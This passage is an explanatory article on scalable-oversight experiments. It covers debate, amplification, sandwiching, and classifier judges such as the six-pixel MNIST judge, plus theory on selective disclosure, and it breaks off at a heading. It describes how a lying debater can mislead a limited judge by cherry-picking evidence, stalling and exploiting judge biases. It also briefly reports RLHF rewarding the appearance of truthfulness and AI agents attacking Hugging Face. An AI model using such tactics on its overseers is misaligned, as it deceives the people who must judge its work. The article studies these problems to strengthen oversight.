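# Information-limited classifiers as stand-ins for human judges in AI debate and amplification experiments

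## Why simulate the judge instead of asking people?

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems that know more or reason better than the people supervising them. Developers steer current models largely with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People score or rank a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict those scores, and the predictions serve as the reward in further training. This works as long as people can tell good outputs from bad ones. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi et al., 2023) describes how, when they can't, RLHF trains a model to sound truthful whether or not it is.

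Debate and amplification are two proposals for extending what people can judge. In debate, two AI agents argue in front of a judge; in amplification, a person answers a hard question by combining AI answers to easier ones. Many experiments on these proposals replace the person with a model that has limited information, such as an image classifier that sees only six pixels of a picture or a language model that cannot read the text under dispute. Researchers had both logical and financial reasons for studying human oversight in this odd way.

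*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), which introduced debate, sorts tasks by how much a person can contribute. A person can demonstrate some tasks, such as picking up a block with a robotic gripper. A person cannot perform others, such as a robot's backflip, but can recognise when they are done well. In a third group, the answers have flaws too subtle for the person to notice. Investigators already face a similar problem. After AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, the evaluation organisation METR had about 1,300 transcripts to analyse, many of them millions of tokens long. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that the team spent roughly $400,000 on AI models to analyse them, and still had doubts about whether the models' reports were truthful. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and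 colleagues) examines one proposed remedy, which is to have another system of equal strength look for the flaws.

### Four ways to choose a vacation

Irving and colleagues explain debate with an ordinary question: where should I go on vacation? Suppose the choice is between Alaska and Bali.

The simplest procedure is to let the judge pick an answer without help. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) call this direct question-answering in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (an LLM is a large language model). It gives a baseline for how often the judge is right.

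In consultancy, a single AI agent tries to convince the judge, who may ask it questions. A coin toss decides whether the agent argues for the right answer or the wrong one. Michael and colleagues introduced this baseline and chose the coin toss deliberately. A model trained on the approval of people who cannot check it may argue for wrong answers some of the time, and the consultant does so half of the time, which makes consultancy a worst case of RLHF. The coin toss also gives the judge the same even odds as a debate between one right and one wrong answer. Kenton and colleagues concede that it probably makes consultancy easy to beat, so a win over consultancy is weaker evidence for debate than a win over direct answering. Even so, *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is already in something like a consultancy.

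Debate adds an opponent. Suppose two agents, Alice and Bob, are asked where the judge should go on vacation. Alice says Alaska. Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer, and the judge leans towards Bob. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate stops when one of them no longer expects to change the judge's mind, and the judge then names a winner. The game is zero-sum. The hope is that training on many such games produces agents whose first answers would survive a debate, so that nobody needs to run one after training. This depends on the empirical claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". In the original game, the agents choose their own answers and may choose the same one, but experimenters usually assign the right answer to one agent and a wrong answer to the other.

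Amplification builds up a training signal for hard problems by combining solutions to easier ones, rather than through a contest (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018, *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*). The traveller splits the vacation question into parts (what each trip costs, what the weather is like in February, how long a passport takes), has an AI assistant answer each part, and combines the answers. The assistant then trains on the combined answer until it can produce it unaided, and the traveller can use the improved assistant on a bigger question. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) writes Amp(M) for the procedure in which a human H answers a question with access to a model M, and adds in a footnote that H need not always be an actual human. A substitute could do either of the human's two jobs, splitting the question and combining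 the answers. In Irving and colleagues' summary of amplification, trained models do both because human time is precious.

### From "thinks better" to "knows more"

Ideally, an experiment would test a human judge against agents far more capable than any person, on questions that nobody can answer. But then nobody could check the judge's verdicts. To measure judge accuracy, meaning how often the judge's verdict is correct, researchers need the right answers in advance, so they have to use questions that somebody can answer. To create a gap between the judge and the agents, they must then find or make a judge who can't answer those questions.

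Another obstacle in 2018 was that existing AI systems were mostly weaker than people, so few could play the wiser party. Irving and colleagues got around this by giving the agents information that the judge could not see and limiting how much they could pass on, which they described as replacing "thinks better" with "knows more". In their demonstration, the judge was a classifier that saw only the few pixels of a handwritten digit that the agents revealed. OpenAI's announcement of the work, *AI safety via debate* (2018), compares the whole image to information beyond human scale and each revealed pixel to one point in a conversation.

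Hiding information is also practical because the experimenter can set the size of the knowledge gap and check it. Michael and colleagues used questions about science-fiction stories from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset, and kept the stories from the judges. In 91% of debates, judges were nearly undecided before hearing any argument, giving each answer a probability between 45% and 55%. The answer key came from earlier annotators, who had all answered these questions correctly when they could read the story without time pressure.

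The weakness of AI systems is no longer much of a reason to simulate the judge. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents devise training methods that reduce failures such as deception. The best of these methods outperformed those that 28 experienced researchers produced in up to eight hours. But experimenters still need an answer key. Chen and colleagues chose the task partly because public benchmarks could score it, and they contrast it with hard-to-supervise work such as scalable oversight.

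Irving and colleagues had already replaced the human judge with an arbitrary program, H, in their theoretical analysis of what debate could achieve in principle. H returns true or false and runs in polynomial time (its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the question). Alone, H can settle only the questions it can compute. With one agent supplying an answer x, it can settle whether there is any x for which H(q, x) is true. This includes problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. With an opponent who may reply y, it can settle whether there is an x such that H(q, x, y) is true for every y. For example, suppose H returns true when vacation destination x is at least as good as destination y. An x that survives every reply is then the best destination, although H never compares more than two places at a time. If the number of turns may also grow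 polynomially, perfect play can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory.

In these proofs, a small, reliable checker is an adequate judge, which gives some support to using a classifier in that role. But Irving and colleagues call the results only analogies. The checker, H, also differs from a person in an important way because it makes no mistakes on the limited range of problems it can solve.

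### What a model judge saves

A person can also serve as the judge, since someone who has not read the story knows as little about it as a model that has not. Michael and colleagues used people, needed 19 participants, and collected data from February to August 2023. *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk about this line of research, describes students coming in for several hours a week over several months.

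Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, collected 6,476 human verdicts in over a thousand hours of annotators' time, or more than nine minutes a verdict. At that rate, a million verdicts would take one person about 75 years of full-time work. Kenton and colleagues made about five million calls to language models across nine tasks. They say they used models instead of the non-expert people in earlier work because of cost and speed of iteration. Even a study that used both, Carro, Mester and colleagues' *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), analyses only 507 human decisions, compared with more than 75,000 by models.

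Human judges also remember what they have read. Khan and colleagues could put the same questions to a model judge in every experiment, but a person who had answered one question about a story could not be used for any other question about it. This left 200 usable questions for all their human experiments combined. A model can judge the same debate twice, with the speakers' order reversed, without the first verdict affecting the second. It also stays the same unless someone retrains it, so if accuracy rises with the same model as judge, the agents must have changed. Human judges improve with practice, and Michael and colleagues encouraged this by showing them the correct answer after each debate.

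Agents that learn from verdicts need a great many of them, because every practice game needs a winner. Even in the small digit experiment, the search procedure that chose the agents' moves played out 10,000 continuations before each pixel and had the classifier score them, which is more than any panel of people could do. For real use, Irving and colleagues proposed training a model on a sample of human verdicts and letting it judge most debates, with occasional checks in which a person and the model judge the same one. The digit classifier, by contrast, never saw a human verdict on a debate. OpenAI made the same distinction in its announcement, writing that the judges should eventually be people, or models trained from sparse human judgments, rather than models that "metaphorically represent humans".

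In a third case, the weak model is the overseer its developer intends to use. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) studies weak judges as a source of reward labels for answers from stronger models. When a developer uses a model judge in practice to produce these labels, the judge is not a substitute for a person, so it hardly matters whether it resembles one.

### Sandwiching: building the gap with people

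*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) develops sandwiching, an experimental design that Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. The researcher picks a task on which a model is more capable than ordinary people but less capable than experts. The non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model by any technique they like, without help from the experts or from anything the experts have written. The experts then mark the result. In the paper's example, people with no clinical training try to make a language model give only sound medical advice, without consulting clinicians or medical literature. Everyone will be in the non-experts' position with more capable systems, but in these experiments the experts can still catch the mistakes.

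In their first trial, Bowman and colleagues gave people an unreliable chat assistant and two sets of hard multiple-choice questions, and used existing answer labels in place of experts. People with the assistant beat the assistant alone by about ten percentage points, and beat their own unaided scores by up to 36. The trial also shows how hard it is to control the gap between supervisor and model when it depends on who takes part. One of the five participants given exam questions scored 84% unaided, against 57% for the other four, and one of the five given timed reading questions scored 89%, against 49%. Both outscored the model. Bowman and colleagues left them out of the results because the design requires supervisors who lack something the model has.

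Others have varied the design. Michael and colleagues had people play the experts too, to stand in for powerful future AI. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies sandwiching to software. Non-experts describe the program they want, and the measure of success is how close they come to what expert supervision would achieve. Kenton and colleagues took the labels from Bowman's version and replaced the non-experts with language models, so no people took part.

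### Two assumptions

Treating an experiment with an information-limited judge as evidence about human oversight requires assuming that limiting a judge's information is a fair substitute for limiting its ability, and that the classifier's errors resemble human errors.

A judge who lacks a fact needs only to hear it, as when the traveller learns about expedited passports and is then as well placed as Bob on that point. A judge who lacks ability, however, may hear everything and still not follow. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate over a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics the judge has never met. The agents would have to narrow their dispute to one inference simple enough to check, and Irving and colleagues leave open whether people are good at checking statements full of words they do not understand. Experiments with hidden information usually also supply evidence that neither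 side can fake, which the harder case may lack. The agents cannot lie about a pixel, and in the reading experiments software verifies each quotation. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without such a check a debater could make up a story in which the wrong answer is right. Kenton and colleagues expect the long-run gap between people and AI to include mathematics, logic and creativity, and argue that the gap in experiments should ideally be of that kind too. Tests that limit the judge's ability instead of what it can see have given less encouraging results for debate.

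Two judges with the same accuracy can have very different effects on an agent trained against them. Suppose each is right eight times in ten. If one errs at random, the agent can't learn to exploit its mistakes. If the other accepts any claim with a precise number attached, an agent rewarded for winning will learn to supply numbers. A useful stand-in therefore has to make mistakes in the same places as people, not just match their overall accuracy.

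People make kinds of errors that a digit classifier does not. Irving and colleagues worry about belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether one already agrees with its conclusion. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) adds that the framing of true evidence can shape how people interpret it, a limitation that a theory of judges with too little computing power does not capture. Language models can judge arguments made in words, but Khan and colleagues saw signs that different things persuade them than persuade people, and Carro and colleagues found that debate improved human judges' accuracy while giving weaker models no comparable gain in most settings. How much such differences matter depends partly on facts about people that we don't yet have. *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* suggests that human judges may have blind spots that no amount of training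 removes, and notes that there is little good evidence on how worried to be because the question falls between established scientific fields.

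## How can a classifier that sees six pixels judge a debate?

Irving and colleagues ran their demonstration on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. Each image is 28 by 28 pixels and shows one white digit on a black background. Two programs see the whole image. Each names a digit, and then they take turns revealing single pixels to the judge. After four or six pixels, the judge's output decides the winner.

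Given six random pixels, the judge picks the right digit 59.4% of the time. When the two players choose the pixels, the player with the right answer wins 88.9% of the time. These numbers measure slightly different things, and one rule of the game accounts for about half of the gap between them.

### Training the judge

The judge is a small convolutional network, a common type of image classifier. Irving and colleagues took its design from a TensorFlow tutorial and changed only the input. An ordinary digit classifier receives one grid of brightness values, but this one receives two grids of the same size. The first is the mask, which has a 1 for each pixel a player has revealed and a 0 everywhere else. The second has the brightness of each revealed pixel and a 0 everywhere else. Players may reveal only pixels that are not black, so the brightness grid alone would show which pixels have been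 revealed. The mask would be needed if players could reveal black pixels, because the brightness grid has a 0 for both black and unrevealed pixels.

Each time an image came up, the training program picked six of its non-black pixels at random, showed them to the network and adjusted the network towards the correct digit. Training ran for 30,000 batches of 128 images, or more than 60 passes through the training set. A second judge, trained on four pixels for 50,000 batches, reached 48.2% accuracy, compared with about 10% for random guessing.

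Irving and colleagues then froze the judge, so it learned nothing from the debates. To keep training it during them, they would have had to give it the right digit after each one, and nobody has the right answer in the situations that debate is meant for.

This two-step arrangement had a precedent in *Interpretable and Pedagogical Examples* (Milli, Abbeel and Mordatch, 2017), which studied a "teacher" network that picks examples to convey a concept to a "student" network. If the two learn together, they can settle on a private code in which, for example, the teacher shows a picture of a giraffe and the student correctly answers "dog". Milli and colleagues instead trained the student on random examples first, then held it fixed while the teacher learned. In one task the concept was a rectangle and the examples were points inside it. The student learned to guess rectangles that contained all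 the points it had received. The teacher, allowed only two points, then learned to give opposite corners, as human teachers also tend to do. Letting the student keep learning alongside the teacher after its training on random examples gave codes no easier to interpret than joint training from the start, so it seems the student had to stay fixed.

Freezing the digit judge likewise ties the meaning of each pixel to real handwriting. A bright pixel in the top right corner counts against a 6 because few 6s in the training set have one there, and the debaters cannot agree on some other meaning. But the teacher in the earlier experiment was trying to help the student, whereas one of the two debaters is trying to make the judge fail. That debater can find mistakes the judge learned in training, which freezing leaves uncorrected. The judge also still treats the pixels as a random sample, although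 the debaters chose them to win.

### The rules and the players

Irving and colleagues assign the true digit to one player, whom they call honest, and a false digit to the other, whom they call the liar. The players take turns revealing pixels, so each reveals three in the six-pixel game and two in the four-pixel game.

At the end, the judge computes ten logits, one for each digit, which are the raw scores that a classifier turns into probabilities. The difference between two logits is the logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities, so a lead of 1.2 means that the network assigns one digit about 3.3 times the probability of the other. The experimenters' program then compares the logits of the two digits the players claimed, ignoring the other eight, and the player whose digit has the higher logit wins. The claims are used only in this comparison. The network never receives them, and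 its input doesn't record who revealed which pixel or in what order.

Both players choose their moves by Monte Carlo tree search, with no neural network and no learning. For each move, the search runs 10,000 rollouts, which are trial continuations played to the end of the game. It uses the results so far to decide which continuations to explore next, and the player then reveals the pixel that the search tried most often.

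To stop the search from settling too early on one pixel, each possible move a in a position s gets an exploration bonus:

U(s, a) = c × P × √(total visits to all moves in s) ÷ (1 + visits to a)

The bonus is large for a pixel the search has seldom tried, and it shrinks with every visit. Irving and colleagues took the rule from the Go program AlphaGo Zero, where the search adds this bonus to each move's average result so far and picks the move with the highest sum. In that program, P is a trained network's estimate of how promising a move is. The digit experiment has no such network, so P is 1 divided by the number of non-black pixels, and c is 1.

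The search plays well but not perfectly, and it gets better towards the end of the game. MNIST images have 150 non-black pixels on average, according to *Spatially-sparse convolutional neural networks* (2014). An image with that many has about 14 billion possible sets of six, so 10,000 rollouts cover very little of the game at the start. By the last pixel, only 145 options remain, and the search can try each one many times.

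### A game with invented scores

Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with an image of a 5. Alice claims that it is a 6 and reveals pixels along the bottom curve that a 5 and a 6 share. Bob, who argues for 5, replies with pixels in the top right corner, where most 6s are blank. The logits below are made up to show how such a contest might go. The real game scores only the final set of six pixels. The last column follows the digit 3, which neither player has mentioned.

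| Pixel | Player | Location | Logit for 5 | Logit for 6 | Logit for 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alice | Lower left of the curve | 0.1 | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| 2 | Bob | Right end of the top bar | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 3 | Alice | Bottom of the curve | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 4 | Bob | Middle of the top bar | 1.8 | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| 5 | Alice | Right side of the curve | 1.9 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| 6 | Bob | Top bar, beside pixel 2 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 2.6 |

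Bob wins because the logit for his digit, 2.4, is higher than the 1.2 for his opponent's. However, the highest logit is for 3, which also has ink at the top right and along the bottom, and Bob had no reason to rule it out.

Suppose Alice had claimed 3 instead. Bob would do better to reveal the short upright stroke at the upper left, which a 5 has and a 3 lacks. The final scores might be 2.3 for 5, 0.9 for 3 and 2.5 for 6, since a 6 also has ink there. Bob wins again because 5 scores higher than 3. Bob has now beaten two lies with two different sets of pixels, but with either set the judge would have picked the wrong digit if it could choose from all ten.

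### Precommitment

In this game Alice has to name a false digit before the first pixel and stick to it, a rule Irving and colleagues call precommitment. They also tried a version without this rule, in which the liar names no digit and wins if the highest of the judge's ten logits is for any wrong digit. Alice would have won both of the games above in that version.

Under precommitment, the experimenters let the liar choose its lie by playing nine games for every image, one for each false digit, and counting the image as a win for the liar if any of the nine lies succeeded. Because the search is partly random, the liar's best result out of nine partly reflects luck. To reduce this effect, they played each of the nine games three times and averaged the results. With six pixels, this took 27 games and 1.6 million rollouts per image for each order of play. Without the averaging, the honest player's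 overall win rate would have been slightly lower, at 87.7% with six pixels and 83.8% with four.

The full results are as follows.

| Pixels | First to move | Judge's accuracy on random pixels | Honest wins, no precommitment | Honest wins, precommitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Honest player | 48.2% | 51.0% | 83.8% |
| 4 | Liar | 48.2% | 68.4% | 86.7% |
| 4 | Mean | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | Honest player | 59.4% | 67.4% | 87.4% |
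| 6 | Liar | 59.4% | 81.5% | 90.4% |
| 6 | Mean | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

### What the headline compares

The 59.4% figure is the judge's accuracy when it picks one digit out of ten, while the 88.9% figure comes from contests between two digits. A reader could reasonably suspect that debate looks good only because choosing between two digits is easier than choosing among ten.

Comparing only two digits at a time doesn't in itself help the honest player, because it has to win all nine comparisons. If the judge saw the same six pixels in all nine games, the true digit would beat every false digit exactly when its logit was the highest of the ten, which is the same test as ordinary classification. Any improvement over 59.4% must therefore come from the choice of pixels.

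Precommitment helps because the honest player knows which false digit it faces and can choose its pixels accordingly. Without precommitment, it needs a single way of playing that holds up against all nine false digits. Precommitment never makes the honest player's task harder, and the invented game shows how it can make the task much easier.

The version without precommitment lets us split the gain in two. With six pixels, letting the players choose what the judge sees raises accuracy by 15.0 points, from 59.4% to 74.4%, and making the liar commit adds another 14.5, bringing it to 88.9%. With four pixels, the two gains are 11.5 and 25.5 points. Precommitment probably helps more in the shorter game because the honest player, with only two pixels to reveal, can hardly rule out nine digits at once but may be able to answer one specific claim.

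The first of these steps is evidence for the basic idea of debate, since the liar picks half of the pixels and the judge still does better than with random ones. Irving and colleagues suggest that an image is more likely to contain pixels that convincingly support the truth than pixels that convincingly support a lie. But the advantage is small under the hardest conditions in the table (four pixels, no precommitment and the honest player moving first), where the honest player wins 51.0% of the time, less than three percentage points above the judge's accuracy on random pixels.

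The 88.9% figure is the share of images, averaged over both orders of play, for which none of the nine possible lies beats the truth. It is not the classifier's accuracy at reading digits from six well-chosen pixels, because the judge never has to choose among all ten digits in a single game. For an agent that chooses its own answer, the 88.9% figure is arguably more relevant than that accuracy, because the agent has no reason to offer a false label if none can win. The agent can gain by lying on the remaining 11.1% of images, where at least one lie wins.

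Irving and colleagues regard precommitment as closer to the debates they have in mind, and include the version without it mainly for illustration. In their vacation example, an agent that has argued for Alaska and then says "Wait, no...Hawaii!" should lose, even if Hawaii is a good idea, because it has abandoned the claim under dispute. They also see the result as a small demonstration of why short debates can work, because once a debater has declared its position, the opponent has far fewer arguments to deal with. But a liar in this game has only nine wrong answers to choose from, and many real questions have far more.

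### The advantage of moving second

The honest player does better when the liar moves first, with or without precommitment. The difference is about three points with precommitment. Without it, the difference is 14 points with six pixels and 17 with four.

Irving and colleagues explain this with a strategy-stealing argument. Suppose that the honest player has a plan that wins when it moves first. If it moves second instead, it can still use that plan by ignoring, on every turn, the pixel that the liar has just revealed. The liar's replies then come one step too early, before the moves they are supposed to answer. A plan that beats the best possible replies will also beat replies made blind. The same reasoning applies to a liar with a winning plan. (It passes over one awkward case, in which the plan calls for a pixel that the opponent has already uncovered.)

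This explains why moving second should be no worse, but not how large the benefit should be. Some of the benefit may come from the search method. The player who moves last picks its final pixel from about 145 options, each of which leads directly to a score. On the move before, its opponent has to consider about 146 pixels and every possible reply to each, which makes more than 21,000 combinations. It has only 10,000 rollouts to search them, so a stronger search might narrow the gap between moving first and second.

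The order of play is a nuisance in real use, where nobody knows in advance which debater is honest. The headline figures are averages over the two orders. For other debates, Irving and colleagues suggest having both agents make their statements at the same time, or running each debate twice with the order reversed.

### Why the successful lies are 8s and 9s

When the judge sees random pixels, its mistakes are spread over many pairs of digits. In debates with precommitment, the lies that succeed are mostly false claims that the digit is an 8 or a 9. A 5 is particularly easy to pass off as an 8, as is a 4 as a 9.

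Irving and colleagues think this is probably an artefact of the ban on revealing black pixels. Adding a stroke or two to a 5 turns it into an 8, and closing the top of a 4 makes it look much like a 9. Most of the ink in a 5 therefore lies where an 8 might have ink too, and the best evidence against the 8 is the black space where its missing strokes would be. The honest player isn't allowed to show that space. In the vacation debate, a similar rule would let Alice list what the traveller has but not point out that the passport is missing.

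Dropping the ban on black pixels would cause another problem, because the judge would be trained on much less information. About four fifths of the pixels in an average MNIST image are black, so six pixels drawn at random would include only about one with any ink. The experimenters could have allowed some black pixels and still kept more ink than a random draw would, but then they would have had to decide how many black pixels to allow.

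The pattern matters when this classifier stands in for a person because it shows that two capable players can turn a judge's scattered errors into a systematic bias. But this particular bias comes from the shapes of digits and a rule about pixels, and Irving and colleagues did not test whether people who saw the same six pixels would make the same mistakes.

### What the experiment leaves out

The experimenters, not the agents, decide which side is honest. Irving and colleagues defend this by arguing that if the honest player beats every possible liar, honesty is the best strategy, and an agent trained to play optimally would adopt it. The argument is sound for images on which the honest player does win against optimal play, but it doesn't show that training would find that strategy. The search has unlimited access to the judge and runs directly on the test images, so it doesn't test what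 agents would learn from one set of debates and carry over to another. Irving and colleagues describe it as the limiting case of agents with no generalisation error. Elsewhere in the paper they worry that agents in training might alternate between honesty and lying. Once both had become honest, they might forget how to expose lies, and one of them could then start lying again and win for a while.

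The only comparison is with random pixels. Without a consultancy condition, we can't tell how much of the improvement depends on having an opponent. *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* aimed to fill this gap in 2026.

The players also cannot fake a pixel, though they can choose which pixels to reveal in a misleading way. Irving and colleagues consider some guarantee of this kind essential, and note that two agents can't usefully debate whether a coin landed heads or tails if nobody reveals the coin. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) calls the digit results promising but asks whether lying is still harder than telling the truth when statements are not easy to check. The strict format is simple enough to analyse mathematically because an argument consists only of revealing a true feature of the world, and *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*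 (2019) bases its model of "feature debate" on this game.

Finally, the players can't use language, so they can't say what a pixel means, challenge each other's interpretations or explain why a stroke in one place rules out a 6. The judge interprets the pixels using only what it learned in training. Irving and colleagues left words out because the language models of 2018 were too weak to debate. They also built a website where people could play a richer version with photographs of cats and dogs. In that version, the debaters may say anything, true or false, and each may reveal one genuine pixel.

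## When do selected facts lead a judge to the truth?

The digit classifier was trained on random pixels but then judged pixels the debaters had chosen in order to win. A smaller example shows why this difference matters. Suppose an image has six cells, each of which looks like part of an A or part of a B. Images of class A have five A-looking cells and one B-looking cell, which may be in any position. Images of class B have the reverse, and the two classes are equally common. The judge knows all of this but can't see the image.

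If the judge uncovers a random cell and it looks like B, the probability of class B is 5/6, because five in six cells of a class B image look that way, compared with one in six for class A. Suppose instead that an advocate for B picked the cell from among those that look like B, with no preference for any position. Every image has at least one such cell, so the advocate could have shown one whatever the class. The judge has therefore learned nothing, and the correct probability is still 1/2.

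A naive judge gets this wrong because it treats every cell as a random draw, whereas a sceptical judge allows for the advocates' motives and gets it right. The table shows the probability each judge assigns to class B when the image is class A and the advocates choose their cells as well as they can.

| What the judge sees | Naive judge | Sceptical judge |
|---|---|---|
| One random cell, which happens to look like B | 5/6 | 5/6 |
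| One cell from B's advocate | 5/6 | 1/2 |
| One cell from each advocate | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Two cells from B's advocate | 1/2 | 0 |
| Two cells from each advocate | 0 | 0 |

With one reveal each, both advocates can always show the kind of cell they want, and the two cells cancel out. With two reveals each, B's advocate has to show an A-looking cell as well, because the image has only one B-looking cell. A's advocate shows two A-looking cells, which no class B image has, and even the naive judge correctly answers A.

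The sceptical judge can reject the false claim without hearing an opponent. A lone advocate for B who must reveal two cells has to show one of each kind, and the judge reasons that an advocate with two B-looking cells would have shown both. For this judge, the example shows the effect of selection but gives no reason to add a second advocate. The naive judge does benefit from a second advocate, because after hearing only B's advocate it ends up undecided, or 5/6 sure of the wrong class if the advocate may stop after one cell.

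### Feature debates

Vojtěch Kovařík and Ryan Carey's *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* generalizes the digit game. It models the world as an infinite list of features, each a number between 0 and 1. A question is a function f of those features, and its true answer is the value of f, also between 0 and 1. In the six-cell example, the features are the cells, and f is 1 for class B and 0 for class A.

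Both debaters see the whole world and name their answers at the same time. They then take turns revealing features, N each, with a random choice of who starts. The model leaves out lies about features, on the grounds that an opponent could point one out and the judge could check it. The judge knows π, the true probability distribution over possible worlds, and ends the debate with the estimate

f̂ = E[f | revealed features],

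which is the average value of f over all the worlds that fit what the debaters have shown. The debater whose answer is closer to f̂ wins. This judge is naive in the sense above, since Kovařík and Carey have it ignore the fact that debaters may select evidence strategically.

Optimal play leads the judge to the truth if f depends on no more than N features, because either debater can then reveal every relevant feature and the other can't prevent it. Fewer reveals may be enough, as with the six cells. But if f depends on even one feature more than N, the judge's error can be as large as the scale allows. Kovařík and Carey construct three kinds of question that cause problems for debate.

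Some questions favor one side. Suppose a plan is safe only if twenty conditions all hold, and they do, but the judge starts out giving each an independent 50% chance. Each debater can reveal ten facts. The honest debater confirms ten of the conditions, while the other reveals irrelevant facts. Ten conditions remain unknown to the judge, who therefore gives the plan a 1 in 1,024 chance of being safe.

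Other questions are unstable. If f depends on whether the number of features equal to 1 is odd or even, a single hidden feature can leave the judge giving each answer probability 1/2. If the judge expects nearly all features to be 0, each newly revealed 1 makes the judge switch from being nearly certain of one answer to being nearly certain of the other, so the last speaker wins.

A dishonest debater can also stall by revealing an unlikely problem with the true answer that the honest debater can resolve only by revealing an equally unlikely fix. In the worst cases, one objection takes several reveals to answer, so a few objections can use up all the reveals the honest debater is allowed.

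Kovařík and Carey propose checking for such failures by reversing the order of speakers. If the result changes a lot, the debate is probably a poor guide to the truth. The digit debates look worse on this test without precommitment, because moving second helped much more without it. But a debate can pass the test and still reach the wrong answer, as the debate on the question with twenty conditions does in either order.

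The model is easier to analyse when each feature is a separate piece of evidence, independent of the others once the answer is known. The judge then adds up the weights of the evidence, measured in log-odds (the logarithm of the odds for one answer against the other). Each debater does best by revealing the strongest facts for their own side, and the order of speakers makes no difference. Whether the judge reaches the truth depends on how each side's weight is spread across its facts. Suppose ten facts support the true answer with a weight of 1 each, and two facts count against it with a weight of 3 each. Starting from even odds, all twelve together put the true answer at +4, or about 98%. After two reveals each, the judge has seen 2 for and 6 against, which puts it at −4, or about 2%. The honest debater needs six reveals to bring the judge back to even odds, and a seventh to make the true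 answer the more likely one.

For some questions, the judge can get close to the truth without seeing everything. In an example from Kovařík and Carey, debaters reveal features one binary digit at a time, and each feature on the list can affect the answer at most half as much as the one before. With 16 reveals per side, the judge's error is at most a sixteenth of the bound on how much the answer can vary.

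A human judge would not know π. Kovařík and Carey suggest studying such a judge by giving the model's judge a mistaken starting belief. That belief would not matter where the debaters can reveal everything relevant, because f̂ then equals f whatever the judge expected. A more serious problem is that the model's judge always knows f and can work out the answer from the full facts, so the model covers judges who lack information but not judges who lack ability.

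### The salesman and the sceptical buyer

Economists had already studied what a sceptical judge can achieve. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, analyses a salesman who knows facts about a product, which he can withhold but not misreport. The salesman earns more when the buyer buys more. In equilibrium, the buyer assumes the worst about anything withheld, so the salesman discloses everything that matters to the purchase.

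The salesman can always disclose everything, so he never makes a report that leaves the buyer with a lower opinion of the product than the full facts would. The buyer's estimate is therefore never too low. But a buyer who understands the salesman's strategy must be right on average, and since there are no low estimates to offset high ones, the estimate can never be too high either.

Milgrom's second version is closer to the pixel game, because the buyer can take in only k of the N facts. It has an equilibrium in which the salesman reports the k most favourable facts, and the buyer assumes none of the others is better than the worst one reported. If a laptop has ten test scores and the salesman shows a 9, a 9 and an 8, the buyer takes the other seven to be 8 or lower. The buyer doesn't learn exactly what those seven scores are, but doesn't mistake the three shown for typical ones.

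This reasoning requires the buyer to know what the salesman wants. Full disclosure also requires the buyer to notice when the salesman is holding something back. A debate meets the first condition, because the judge knows which answer each side is defending. The second is harder to meet, because someone judging a dispute about a long document rarely knows how many useful passages it contains. Milgrom mentions the case where the number of facts is uncertain but doesn't analyse it.

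People may also fail to draw the inference when they could. *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning* reports a laboratory experiment comparing senders who could disclose one attribute with senders who could disclose two. Senders with two attributes disclosed more unfavourable information because they expected receivers to grow suspicious on seeing only one, but the receivers did not become more suspicious. In an experiment closer to the pixel game, Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026, *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*) had senders pick verifiable evidence from a larger pool. Their results confirm the theory's main qualitative predictions, but people can respond in the predicted direction and still discount selected evidence too little.

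An opponent can make up for some of this. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, find that a sophisticated and well-informed decision-maker may not need competing sources. When the decision-maker is unsophisticated or poorly informed, competition isn't generally enough to bring out all the relevant information, but if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, it can reduce or even remove the need for scepticism and prior knowledge. In the six-cell example, competition isn't enough after one reveal from each advocate, when the naive judge is still undecided, but it is after two, when the judge gets the right answer.

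As Gentzkow and Kamenica summarise Milgrom and Roberts, competition brings out all the information if, whatever the truth is, at least one party wants it known. A debate in which one side defends the right answer meets this condition, but that side also needs enough reveals to make its case. In the question with twenty conditions, the honest debater would reveal all twenty but is allowed only ten reveals.

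When debaters can present only a few arguments, it matters which ones the judge will accept. Glazer and Rubinstein (2001), in *Debates and Decisions*, treat debate as a way for an uninformed listener to get information from two informed opponents, and ask what the rules of argument should be. As Blanchenay (2010) describes their model, each of five aspects supports one of two outcomes, and the listener wants the outcome that most of them support. Showing three aspects on the same side would prove which outcome that is, but a debater may not be able to show three.

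A rule can help in the six-cell example. Suppose the judge announces in advance that only the top-left cell will count, and that B's advocate loses unless that cell looks like B. The advocate can no longer choose the evidence, so the cell is as good as a random one, and the judge is right five times in six. But this works only if the judge knows enough about the problem to choose a useful test beforehand, and sticks to it even when the advocate offers more striking evidence.

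### Merlin, Morgana and Arthur

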